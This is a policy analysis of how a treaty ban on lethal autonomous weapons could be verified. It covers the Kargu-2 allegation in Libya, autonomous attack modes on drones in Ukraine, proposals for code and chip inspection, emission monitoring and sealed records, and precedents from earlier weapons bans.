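The allegation about the Kargu-2 comes from a United Nations (2021) report by the panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which describes how they were set up. Of the fighting in 2020, it wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were attacked by armed drones *or* by autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. That sentence does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked any particular person without an operator's order.

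Few of the battlefield signs help with this case, because the two paragraphs on these attacks give no reaction times, flight logs or witness accounts of a particular strike. The panel did identify the weapon as a Kargu-2, listed it among the arms transferred in breach of the embargo, gave 27 May 2020 as the date of identification, and held Turkey responsible. For another item on the list, it claimed more than 80% confidence based on pictures of wreckage. Such pictures can identify a model but seldom show the mode in which it attacked.

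A press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database noted that the panel did not say whether anyone was hurt and that the UN declined to comment. Considered alongside the Turkish denial, the evidence supports the conclusion that a weapon described as capable of autonomous attack was in Libya, but leaves open whether anyone used it that way.

Investigators could have used sealed records to answer that question, but only if the users had kept them. The transfer violated the embargo, so registering the weapons would have meant admitting the violation. Covert suppliers and the forces they arm are the least likely to join such a scheme.

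### Attacks without a radio link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock", according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The article draws on a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator chooses and marks a target, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. The Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink satellites, can also lose its connection if it dives steeply.

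A drone that hits the target its operator marked is not an autonomous weapon, so losing the link before impact proves little. It does complicate the record scheme, because the console may be unable to send the drone an identifier after the attack, and the drone may be unable to send its last data before destroying itself, as Altmann's variant requires. Investigators would still have the console's record of the marked target, but that record would not show whether the lock switched from one truck to another in the final two seconds.

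The human decision can also come much earlier. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a soldier at a launch site using a laptop to program each drone with a target. The unit attacks bases, ammunition depots and air defences dozens of kilometres away. At 150 km/h, a drone would need 24 minutes to fly 60 km. If nobody watches the end of the flight, the record can show a valid order to strike an air-defence launcher that has since moved.

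In a more troubling arrangement, the operator chooses only an area. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, said that a drone that has lost contact can search that area and identify a target itself. In that case, nobody would have chosen the particular target. The expert thought fully autonomous weapons were still premature, partly because an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

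Someone on the ground could not tell this attack from one with a target lock. In both cases, a drone without a radio link hits a truck, and the wreck may contain the same camera, chip and receiver. The console's record could show the difference, because it would contain a marked truck if the operator had locked a target, and only a marked area otherwise. Sealed records are therefore still useful when drones finish their attacks alone, provided that the treaty defines what the operator must mark.

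The most explicit claim of a fully autonomous attack came from a manufacturer. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that his drones had flown in "Terminator Mode" in a test and killed Russian soldiers. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that the test had taken place two years earlier, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed it near Chasiv Yar. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said that there was no connection to the drones and no video, that the drones would kill everything they saw in the area, and that his company had not repeated the trial.

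Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in what his drones can do, and Small Wars Journal treated the claim as unconfirmed. According to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons in late August 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack, although officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

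If the account is true, it is discouraging for outside verification. The company's owner brought the test to public attention, after two years in which reaction times, wrecks and witnesses had not. Under the 2013 scheme, a registered drone in this mode would have had a launch order but no order to attack anyone. But an armed force conducting a secret trial would have good reason to use an unregistered drone.

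More evidence came from a wreck in August 2026. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, in the remains of a Russian drone. The recognition software was unencrypted and still readable, so one obstacle Kallenborn had feared was absent. Readable software can show what kinds of object a drone could recognise. But a target lock may use similar software, so proving that the drone chose its own target would require further evidence, such as a flight log that records no marked target or code that starts an attack without waiting for a command.

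The investigators in this case also belonged to one side in the war. A treaty organization would have to examine the computer itself and establish that nobody had changed its memory after the crash. The finders could help by copying the memory on the day they recovered the drone and giving the organization a hash of the copy. The hash would reveal any later changes to the copy, but it would not rule out tampering in the first few hours.

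## Inspecting parts of a weapon, its chips and its code

Sealed records and wrecks provide evidence only after an attack. Inspectors who examined a weapon beforehand might find an autonomous mode that its owner was saving for a major war. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a policy researcher, made the fullest proposal for such inspections in *AI Verification* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He adopted Nitze's standard that violations be detected in time to respond, but added that even weaker checks are useful if they leave a state unsure whether it can cheat unnoticed.

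Mittelsteadt accepted that states would not open all of a weapon's software. He cited the post by Gubrud and Altmann for the view that inspectors would need all of it. They had called this view a "common remark" and proposed sealed records as a way around the problem. Mittelsteadt instead argued that the demand for full access treats a weapon as a single unit, whereas a drone consists of subsystems for sensing, navigation, communication, targeting and firing. He pointed out that an iPhone has an AI assistant and a flashlight application, and that Apple would show an inspector the flashlight's code much more readily than the whole operating system.

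### Open and closed zones

Mittelsteadt divided a weapon's subsystems into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed. In a verification zone, inspectors can read the code, look at the hardware and find out where instructions come from. A quarantine zone may contain the operating system, secret software or anything else the owner wants to protect. Inspectors presume that it contains AI, even if it does not, so they do not need to look inside. They only have to establish that nothing in it can fire the weapon.

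The simplest way to guarantee this is to leave the zones physically unconnected. If the weapon-release subsystem needs data from elsewhere, a checkpoint between the zones authenticates each instruction and passes on only the kinds that the open zone may accept. Mittelsteadt expected the checkpoint's code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand.

In his main example, an inspector wants to know whether a military drone can use force without a human decision. The owner opens the subsystem that releases the weapons and keeps others closed, such as the one that manages fuel. The inspector looks for AI in the release subsystem, then traces that subsystem's inputs. If an instruction to fire can come from a closed subsystem, the inspector cannot rule out that an AI sent it. If such instructions come only from an open subsystem without AI, the drone passes.

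The test represents the drone as boxes joined by arrows, with one arrow for each route an instruction can take. The drone passes if every route from a closed box to the release mechanism goes through a checkpoint that stops commands to fire. A single missed arrow invalidates the result, so inspectors also have to check the wiring and any memory the subsystems share. They would still have far less code to read. If a drone runs five million lines of code, and the release subsystem and checkpoint account for 5,000 of them, inspectors need to read a thousandth of the total.

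Mittelsteadt wanted states to agree on which subsystems to open to inspection, and perhaps to label the components and explain the code in comments. Designers would keep their most secret technology out of those subsystems and seek an advantage elsewhere. He conceded that existing weapons are too interconnected to divide easily, that a checkpoint might slow the system down, and that openness could help hackers. He expected states to make the changes gradually as they built new weapons. Until then, most weapons in service would remain outside the scheme.

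### Tracing the order to a human

A remotely operated drone receives its order to fire by radio. An armed force would want to keep inspectors out of the radio and its decryption equipment, and Mittelsteadt himself expected states to insist on keeping them out of the operating system. If the order passes through any of these closed parts, inspectors must presume that an AI could have sent it. If this rule were applied strictly, most existing drones would fail inspection, including those whose crews decide on every attack.

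Mittelsteadt mentioned authentication at the checkpoint but did not work out how it would solve this problem. One solution is a digital signature. The operator's console signs each order with a secret key, and the checkpoint holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. Let *m* be the order, *n* a number that rises with each order, and *S_k* the signature function with the console's secret key *k*. The console sends

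(*m*, *n*, *S_k*(*m*, *n*)).

The checkpoint releases the weapon only if the signature is valid and *n* is higher than in the last order it accepted. A program in the closed zone can block or delay the message but cannot forge one. Once the checkpoint has accepted order 417, the program cannot reuse it, because the next order must be numbered 418 or higher. Each order would also need an expiry time, since the program could otherwise hold it back for twenty minutes and pass it on when different people were near the target.

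If a weapon fires only on signed orders, much of the inspection moves from the weapon to the console on the ground. Anything that can use the secret key can fire the weapon, so inspectors would have to confirm that no program at the console can sign orders by itself. One design would store the key in a small open device that signs only when somebody presses a button wired directly to it.

The checkpoint also needs protection from the closed operating system. An operating system ordinarily controls the memory of every program that runs under it, so it could alter the checkpoint or bypass it. Giving the checkpoint its own processor would prevent this. Another option is a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. One such core, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, and researchers have mathematically proved that it meets its specification. A state could open a core of this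 size to inspectors and keep the rest of the operating system closed.

### When the machine chooses and the human confirms

A signed order shows that someone at the console wanted the weapon to fire, but not who chose the target. Mittelsteadt allowed for "centaur checkpoints", which would let an AI in a closed zone send targeting coordinates but not the command to fire. The operator would then decide when to launch a missile from the drone, but the computer in the closed zone would set the missile's target. For example, that computer could show the operator a tank while giving the missile the coordinates of a house.

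Including the coordinates in the signed order would prevent this substitution when the target is a building or a parked vehicle, but not when it is a moving truck. The truck will be somewhere else when the missile arrives, so software has to update the coordinates during the flight. Inspectors who cannot see that software cannot tell whether it is still following the same truck.

A drone passes Mittelsteadt's test even if the machine proposes the target and the operator merely confirms it. The order came from a human by a route open to inspection, and the release subsystem contains no evidence of how long the operator looked at the screen. Inspectors could detect a release routine that treats ten seconds of silence as approval, but only if the timer is in a part they can inspect. If the timer were hidden in a closed console, its output would look like an ordinary human order.

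Mittelsteadt's emphasis on AI can also mislead. An autonomous weapon such as the Harpy can recognise a radar signal without AI, so a subsystem free of AI may still contain a simple program that chooses targets. Inspectors should therefore require that each order come from a human. Mittelsteadt included this requirement, but he often wrote as if showing that a subsystem contained no AI would be enough.

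His example also depends on a drone that releases a weapon. A loitering munition carries its warhead into the target, so steering it is part of the attack, and inspectors would have to examine the guidance software, including the target recognition that states most want to hide. A checkpoint on the fuse would be less intrusive, because it could keep the warhead unarmed until an operator sent a signed order. But where jamming cuts the radio link before impact, the operator has to send the order early, and the uninspected guidance computer could still switch targets afterwards. The method suits a Reaper much better than the small attack drones common in Ukraine.

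### Looking for AI chips

States that refuse to show any code might accept a hardware inspection. Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors open a subsystem and look for an AI chip, meaning a graphics processor or a chip designed specifically for AI. Such chips do many calculations in parallel, use less precise numbers, reach their memory faster and often have special circuits for multiplying matrices. He reasoned that if the release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere, an AI probably does not control it. He called the method blunt and recommended it as a first check before a more intrusive one.

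Mittelsteadt concluded that inspectors would be able to identify most AI systems in vehicles and machines by their chips. He drew on a January 2019 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey about application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips built for a single type of task. By his account, McKinsey predicted that ASICs designed for AI would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years, replacing general-purpose processors.

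Ukrainian investigators reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Russian drone in August 2026, which supports only part of this expectation. The Orin combines a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, so it counts as an AI chip under Mittelsteadt's definition, but it is not built only for AI. The find shows that hardware suited to image recognition is small enough for an attack drone. A single wreck is poor evidence of what most small drones carry, so it cannot confirm a forecast about market shares.

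Chips that combine AI circuits with an ordinary processor also make inspection harder. Since 2017 Apple has built circuits for neural networks into the main processor of its phones, so an inspector would find no separate AI chip in the current version of Mittelsteadt's example. As more ordinary processors include such circuits, an inspector who finds them will learn less about what a weapon is for, because a lawful drone may use them just to avoid trees.

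Mittelsteadt acknowledged that general-purpose processors can also run AI and may be enough for small drones. A rough calculation supports him. A four-core, 2 GHz processor that performs eight operations per core per cycle can do at most 64 billion operations a second. If a small recognition network needs 5 billion operations per picture and the processor reaches half its maximum speed, it can examine about six pictures a second. A truck travelling at 36 km/h moves less than two metres between pictures.

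He suggested that regulators need not worry much about autonomous weapons too slow to be a real threat, and he expected expensive weapons to use the fastest suitable chips. This is reasonable for a combat aircraft, but a slow drone can still hunt parked trucks. For small drones, Mittelsteadt was more cautious than Kallenborn about drawing conclusions from a missing AI chip. A technician can also get around an inspection before use by plugging in a small computer after the inspectors leave.

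### Detecting changes to inspected code

Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors hash the approved code, either for the whole weapon or only for the open zone, and check the hash again on later visits. He also imagined a device in the weapon that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result to an observer, so inspectors would not always have to travel.

Armed forces update software for many lawful reasons, so a changed hash is not necessarily suspicious. Monthly updates to a fleet would change the hash of its complete software each time, and any of them could conceal an autonomous mode. But the code of the release subsystem and its checkpoint might stay the same for years. Hashing therefore works best when the open zone is small and the owner can update everything else without changing it.

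Mittelsteadt discussed one limit, that somebody might break the hash function, but considered it immensely improbable. A cheater would more likely have the weapon report the old hash. Inspectors can make this harder by sending a random number *r* and requesting *H*(*r*, *C*), the hash of *r* and the code *C* together. Because *r* is new each time, a stored hash will not match.

A device running unapproved code could still keep a copy of the approved code in spare memory and compute the hash from that copy. If the checkpoint has its own small memory, inspectors can fill the unused space with random data and include that data in the hash. This leaves no room for the copy, unless the owner has added memory that the inspectors did not find. Inspectors would also have to check that the checkpoint controls the release mechanism and that there is no second controller.

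Mittelsteadt also suggested preserving approved code through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but people cannot understand it. A state could give inspectors a scrambled copy to compare later, line by line, with the version in the weapon. According to Mittelsteadt, the US military research agency DARPA estimated that the best existing methods took about a day's work to defeat. DARPA was paying for research on stronger methods.

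Obfuscation has little advantage over hashing for this purpose. It would avoid the risk that two programs share a hash, a risk Mittelsteadt judged tiny. But the state would have to hand over working code. Someone who obtained the target-recognition software could run it on thousands of pictures and learn which decoys fool it, without understanding the code. Mittelsteadt also warned that outsiders might find vulnerabilities in scrambled code, and he thought the technique was probably less secure than hashing.

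### Monitoring a processor's emissions

Electronic devices give off weak electromagnetic signals as they work. Mittelsteadt called these signals Van Eck radiation and proposed attaching a sensor to an inspected weapon to monitor them. Without reading the code, the sensor would learn the signals that the approved software normally produces and alert inspectors when it detected unfamiliar ones. Mittelsteadt wrote that researchers in one study had detected malware more than 99% of the time, and that the method could reveal violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

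Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, the study he relied on, tested small computers in a laboratory. They recorded the signals of an uninfected device and cut them into overlapping pieces, each about five millionths of a second long. These pieces formed a dictionary. While monitoring a device, the system replaced each new piece of signal with the closest match in the dictionary. If *x_i* is the measured signal at sample *i* and *y_i* the signal rebuilt from the dictionary, the error is

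*e_i* = (*x_i* − *y_i*)².

The system averaged this error, usually over 256 samples, and raised an alarm if the average exceeded a threshold. It needed only recordings of normal operation, not examples of malware.

The largest experiment used a programmable test board running three small programs. Of 2,009 runs, 424 contained malicious activity. Most of these simulated either ransomware or an attack that floods a network with traffic. Only 22 involved modified program code, the closest to what would worry a treaty inspector. To catch all the modifications, the researchers had to accept false alarms in up to 1% of the clean runs for two programs and up to 12% for the third.

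They also built a syringe pump, a temperature controller for a soldering iron and a robot arm, each run by an Arduino Uno, a simple controller popular with hobbyists. For each device they tested 25 clean runs and 25 infected runs, and the system detected every attack without a false alarm. The change to the temperature controller was only two lines of code, so the method can detect some very small modifications.

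Many of the study's figures above 99% are areas under the curve (AUC), not detection rates. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. At a distance of three metres, the AUC was still between 98% and 99% for the three test programs. Noise affected the AUC much more than distance did.

| Signal power compared with noise | AUC |
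|---|---|
| 100 times as strong | 99.6% |
| 10 times as strong | 95.2% |
| About 3 times as strong | 67.4% |

Interference from a combat drone's motors, radios and any radar, or from jamming, could cause false alarms, although the system can filter out interference far from the processor's own frequency. Mittelsteadt also mentioned power lines, ageing chips and changes in the behaviour of AI software as possible causes. If 500 drones each fly once a day and 1% of lawful flights trigger an alarm, inspectors will receive about five false alarms a day.

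Khan and colleagues wrote that their method would be hard to extend to larger programs, because the dictionary must cover almost everything a program normally does. Twenty nested yes-or-no choices allow 1,048,576 paths. The researchers left processors with several cores, such as those in modern phones and the Jetson, to future research.

The researchers also assumed that their reference recordings were clean and that nobody could tamper with the monitor. These assumptions suit a hospital that wants to protect its pumps from hackers, but under an autonomous weapons treaty the owner is the suspect. The owner might run the forbidden mode while inspectors were making the reference recording, and its signals would then enter the dictionary as normal.

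The sensor detects only running code, so it could also miss an autonomous mode that stays switched off until a war. Even when the mode is running, it might be hard to detect, because software that skips the wait for approval can use the same routines as before to select a target and fire. The system compares each short piece of signal with the dictionary but does not check their order, so it might find only familiar pieces. Khan and colleagues did not test this case. Their results justify further research on simple, isolated components, such as a checkpoint, but not Mittelsteadt's confidence about a complete weapon.

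### Who would do the inspecting

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of experts, began work in 2017 to advise the GGE. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, coordinated the panel, and the German Foreign Office funded it. iPRAW's four-page *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) outlines the challenges of verifying a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), such as a new CCW protocol, and possible solutions. The panel wrote it to inform policymakers, not to design a verification regime.

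iPRAW's other work concentrated more on people than on machines. In iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021), the panel recommended that a regulation focus on human control in the use of force. This is closer to Gubrud and Altmann's approach than to Mittelsteadt's. However, in a statement to the GGE, iPRAW described predictability as a technical feature of a weapon. Limits on how commanders use an unpredictable weapon may reduce the harm, the panel explained, but do not make the weapon itself more predictable. Somebody would still have to test the machine.

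A state could inspect its own weapons. In November 2017 Article 36 suggested to the GGE that stronger national weapon reviews could help implement a future rule on human control. A state's own reviewers can read code that it would never show to foreigners, and they can demand changes before the weapon enters service. But other states have to take the result on trust, so a review does little to ease their fear of cheating by a rival. iPRAW concluded in its statement that national reviews alone were not sufficient.

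Another problem is that states differ greatly in how thoroughly they review new weapons. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) found these differences when it compared the United States, Russia, China, Japan, and Germany together with the European Union. It also found hardly any national legislation or strategy specifically about autonomous weapons. It recommended that states exchange methods for testing AI, including the data used to train it. The panel also judged that traditional export controls could not contain the technologies that make weapons autonomous, because those controls concentrate on hardware. Inspectors who look only for chips would have a similar difficulty.

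A customer may have more influence than a treaty inspector, because a manufacturer that wants the sale has a reason to open part of its product to inspection. In a brief on African states, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, argues that buyers often cannot check suppliers' claims about how a weapon identifies targets or when it withholds force. It proposes writing enforceable conditions into purchase contracts and setting up regional facilities to test whether weapons meet them. This would help importing states, but large producers such as the United States and Russia could avoid the tests by building their own weapons.

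### Inspection compared with sealed records

In their post, Gubrud and Altmann also called for routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, manufacture, store or use remotely operated and nearly autonomous weapons. The main difference from Mittelsteadt's proposal was that their inspectors would not read the weapons' software, while his would read the part that controls the use of force.

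| Method | What outsiders learn | When it provides evidence | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open zones | Code and connections of the release subsystem | Before use | A hidden connection, or a program at the console that sends the orders |
| Chip inspection | Which processors the weapon has | Before use | Recognition software on an ordinary processor, or a chip added later |
| Code hashing | Whether the code has changed | Between inspections | A false report of the hash, or frequent lawful updates |
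| Emission monitoring | Whether the processor's activity is familiar | While the code runs | Noise, or a forbidden mode recorded as normal |
| Sealed records | Times of orders and shots, and details of an attack if the state releases them | After an attack | An unregistered weapon or a staged approval |

Inspection is more useful than a record of attacks against a state that keeps an autonomous mode in reserve, because an inspector might discover before a war that the release subsystem accepts orders from a closed computer. The record is more useful when a weapon that looks lawful attacks the wrong target, because it could show which target the operator marked and what was on the screen, while the inspection would have shown that the weapon needed a human order.

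Inspection also suits weapons that destroy themselves, because inspectors can examine them before launch instead of depending on a last transmission over a failing radio link. If there were a million cheap drones, too many to examine one by one, inspectors could compare a random sample with an approved design. The checkpoint would have to cost very little, because a $100 part, a minor expense on a multimillion-dollar aircraft, would add a fifth to the price of a $500 drone.

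The strongest arrangement would combine a checkpoint open to inspection with sealed records. If inspectors have confirmed that the weapon cannot fire without a signed order, a matching record is much better evidence that the order caused the shot. A state would have to open its weapons partially to inspectors and accept a permanent record of their use. It could still evade both requirements by building a second, undeclared fleet without checkpoints or sealed records.

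## Whether a ban needs verification at all

Sealed records and inspections are worthwhile only if states would not keep a ban without them. Many supporters of a ban paid little attention to whether this was true. States have prohibited several kinds of weapon without verification, and some of those bans have held for decades. Whether a ban on autonomous weapons could also hold without verification depends largely on how much a state would gain by secretly breaking it.

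### Two reasons to ban a weapon

A humanitarian ban protects people from a cruel or indiscriminate weapon. It works mainly by establishing a norm, a shared expectation that armed forces do not use the weapon. Governments write the norm into national law and military manuals and report on what they have done, and journalists and campaigners expose those who break it. A violation harms its victims but seldom threatens the other members of the treaty, so they can keep to the ban despite a few violations.

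The norm needs public support, and there was some early evidence of it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC cited a June 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 68% of those with an opinion opposed the move towards autonomous weapons. Opposition reached 73% among active-duty military personnel, but a representative sample of that size would include only a handful of them. The survey also could not show whether people would still object during a war their country was losing.

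An arms-control ban protects its members from one another. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued that autonomous weapons also need this kind of ban. They expected an arms race because the parts are cheap and commercially available and the software is easy to copy or steal. They also feared that two swarms deployed close together would have to react within a fraction of a second, so that a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start a war.

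They pointed out that civilian software already produces such runaway reactions. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million, but no one bought it, so no one was hurt. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped bring down share prices in New York, automatic safeguards suspended trading, whereas two states on the edge of war have no higher authority that could suspend their weapons.

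Altmann and Sauer also thought that swarms would make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting. The attacker risks no crews, the drones can be cheap and disposable, and a defender has trouble stopping many of them arriving at once from several directions. Swarms might even threaten nuclear missile launchers and command posts. Even if an attacker doubted that such a strike would succeed, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. A state with a hidden swarm would gain most in the first hours of a war, so its rivals would want evidence of the swarm before a war began.

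By their own account, though, machines can provoke each other only when both sides have them. If one state cheats and its rival's weapons still need human orders, the rival may be defeated in a surprise attack, but no exchange between two swarms can start a war by accident. A ban that most states kept would therefore reduce the risk of accidental war even if nobody could check it, though it would do much less to prevent a planned attack.

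A simple inequality shows where the two views part. Let *b* be what a state expects to gain by cheating, *s* what it would lose if others found out, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating pays when

*b* > *p* × *s*.

If the loss from exposure would be ten times the gain from cheating (*b*), a 10% chance of exposure (*p*) is enough to make cheating pointless. If the gain is 80% of the loss, the chance has to be at least 80%. The humanitarian view suits weapons with a small *b*, and Altmann and Sauer essentially argue that *b* is large for autonomous swarms. Even a strong norm fails if *p* is zero, because nobody can shame a state for undetected cheating.

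### How earlier bans have fared

Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 paper cited precedents with and without verification. The table adds the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors either.

| Banned weapon | Means of checking | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets (1899) | None | Armies have mostly kept to ordinary bullets in war; many police forces use expanding ones |
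| Fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980) | None | No well-documented use |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | None | Occasional allegations, but no established use to blind soldiers in war |
| Biological weapons (1972) | None | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Annual reports, requests for clarification, fact-finding missions, a civil-society monitor | Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines; Yemen admitted a violation that took place in 2011 |
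| Cluster munitions (2008) | Annual reports, requests for clarification, the same monitor | Members have destroyed the stocks they declared; no confirmed use by a member |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Declarations and international inspectors | Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The table cannot show which treaties states obey best, because the number of known violations depends on how hard people look for them. The chemical weapons treaty has the best-documented violations partly because it has a permanent staff of investigators, while nobody routinely checks for weapons that injure with undetectable fragments.

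Most of the successful bans without verification cover weapons that armies hardly needed. A plastic fragment has little advantage over a metal one, and an army that cannot blind enemy soldiers can still shoot them. Before blinding lasers were banned, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a series of expert meetings on them. Human Rights Watch and IHRC recount that one participant said he could not introduce the weapons in his country because the public would find them repulsive. In that country, public opposition outweighed the weapons' benefit before the treaty existed. The laser ban also covers only use and transfer, not production, so there are no prohibited factories to look for.

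The biological weapons treaty shows that a member may cheat when it sees a large advantage in doing so. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty entered into force. This is the strongest precedent for the arms-control view, and the software for an autonomous weapon is easier to hide than a secret laboratory.

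The treaties on mines and cluster munitions do without regular inspections partly because violations are visible. Mines stay in the ground for years, and cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that an expert can identify from a photograph. Researchers who monitor these treaties can use this evidence without a government's help. An autonomous drone may leave the same crater and wreckage as a drone with an operator, so researchers monitoring a ban on autonomous weapons would have much less evidence.

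The mine treaty does resemble the software problem in one respect, because it bans mines that a victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by command. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats this distinction as a precedent for requiring human control. The American Claymore mine can work with either a tripwire or a hand-held trigger, so an inspector who finds one in storage cannot tell how soldiers will use it. Members may keep Claymores if they use them only by command, and the monitor asks them to report how they ensure this. The treaty has survived without a better check, although the stakes are lower because a few Claymores with tripwires would not decide a war.

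The right to inspect may also go unused. Members of the mine treaty can send a fact-finding mission to a country under suspicion, and members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but neither had happened by 2022. Governments evidently preferred quieter inquiries to a public accusation, and they might be just as reluctant to demand the sealed record of an attack.

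A humanitarian norm can also weaken when a state fears invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. The withdrawals were lawful, and better verification would not have prevented them, since Russia had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would have the same weakness, even with excellent inspectors.

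These precedents suggest that an unverified ban could restrain the use of autonomous weapons where they bring little advantage, for example in policing or against a weak opponent. They do little to reassure a state that fears a surprise attack by a hidden swarm.

### What campaigners proposed

Human Rights Watch and IHRC told CCW delegates in 2013 that an absolute ban would be simpler and arguably cheaper to enforce than rules about how to use autonomous weapons. They said such rules would require other states to monitor each use and argue about whether it was lawful, whereas any use would violate a ban, and the stigma would probably deter even "rogue actors".

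The memorandum gave Syria as an example, because international criticism of its chemical weapons had given it reason to disarm. But Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes as well as criticism, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 despite the stigma. The treaty's inspectors did find traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, so the case supports having inspectors more than relying on stigma.

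The claim that a ban is simpler also depends on observers recognising a banned weapon in action. The memorandum would have allowed remote-controlled drones, so anyone who saw a drone attack would still have to find out whether a person had ordered it. A ban was supposed to avoid such case-by-case inquiries. The proposed research ban has a similar difficulty. It would cover technology that can only serve fully autonomous weapons or that developers explicitly intend for them. An informant could reveal that intention, but it would often not be evident from a visit to a laboratory.

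Human Rights Watch and IHRC made both humanitarian and arms-control arguments for a ban. They warned that if one country acquired the weapons, others might follow to avoid falling behind, and they wanted to prevent this by banning development and production as well as use. This raises the question of how rivals would know that development had stopped, but the memorandum described no way for them to check.

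In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published the main elements of a proposed treaty, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC had prepared. States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and weapons that select people as targets. States would have to take specific measures to keep all other target-selecting weapons under human control, such as limiting how long and over what area they operate.

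In its 2020 report, Human Rights Watch finds a legal precedent for each element of the proposed treaty but covers compliance in one paragraph. It suggests that regular reports would make monitoring easier, that verification and compliance mechanisms could help prevent violations, and that meetings of the treaty's members could identify gaps. It considered the details "beyond the scope of this report". Campaigners therefore accepted that verification might be useful but did not design any. They may have seen little need, since the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions had succeeded without inspectors.

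Some of the campaign's rules would be much easier to check than others. Radar might show that a drone had searched an area for six hours when the limit was one hour. The ban on selecting people as targets would be harder to verify. It concerns target profiles, which are data such as weight, heat or sound that represent a type of target. Inspectors would need to see the profiles stored in the weapon, and a technician could add one for human beings after they left.

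Altmann and Sauer were also campaigning for a ban, as members of ICRAC, and modeled its form on the blinding-laser protocol. That protocol prohibits a military practice without restricting laser technology, and they wanted a ban on autonomous weapons to leave AI and robotics similarly unrestricted. They did not claim that the new ban could do without verification, as the protocol does. They hoped the ban's advantages would persuade governments to spend what was needed to solve the verification problem.

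Sealed records only partly address the surprise attack that their proponents feared, because a state could save its autonomous weapons for that attack. Records from peacetime and small conflicts might still build trust, and they would reveal whether a state had used the weapons earlier.

### Why a state's own review is not verification

International law already requires the weapon reviews that the organization Article 36 wanted to strengthen. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In practice, lawyers, engineers and medical experts may examine the weapon's design, test results and intended use. They can reject the weapon or set conditions, such as forbidding its use in towns.

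A good weapons review can stop a government from breaking the law by mistake, but rival states have to take the result on trust. A government that wanted a secret autonomous mode could hide it from the reviewers or order them to approve it. Altmann and Sauer noted that only a few states carry out these reviews at all, and that none has to share the results.

Reviewers also decide whether a weapon can be used lawfully, whereas a treaty inspector would check whether it selects its own targets. As long as no treaty bans autonomous weapons, reviewers can find that a weapon selects its own targets and still approve it. Under a ban, they would have to establish whether a person or the weapon selects the targets, but other states would still have only the government's word for the result, if the government disclosed anything.

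States could make reviews more informative by publishing a summary of each one, including the tests performed and the conditions imposed. They could also give the treaty organization a hash of the full review and release the text during an inquiry. The hash would prove that the state had not rewritten the review after an accident, but not that the review was honest or that the weapon still ran the software the reviewers had examined.

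### UNIDIR's studies

The job of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is to supply states with ideas for disarmament talks. Besides its work on meaningful human control, it published studies between 2014 and 2022 on the ethics of autonomous weapons, accidents, cyber operations, algorithmic bias, swarms, and the data that military systems depend on. None of these studies appears to set out a method inspectors could use to check compliance with a ban.

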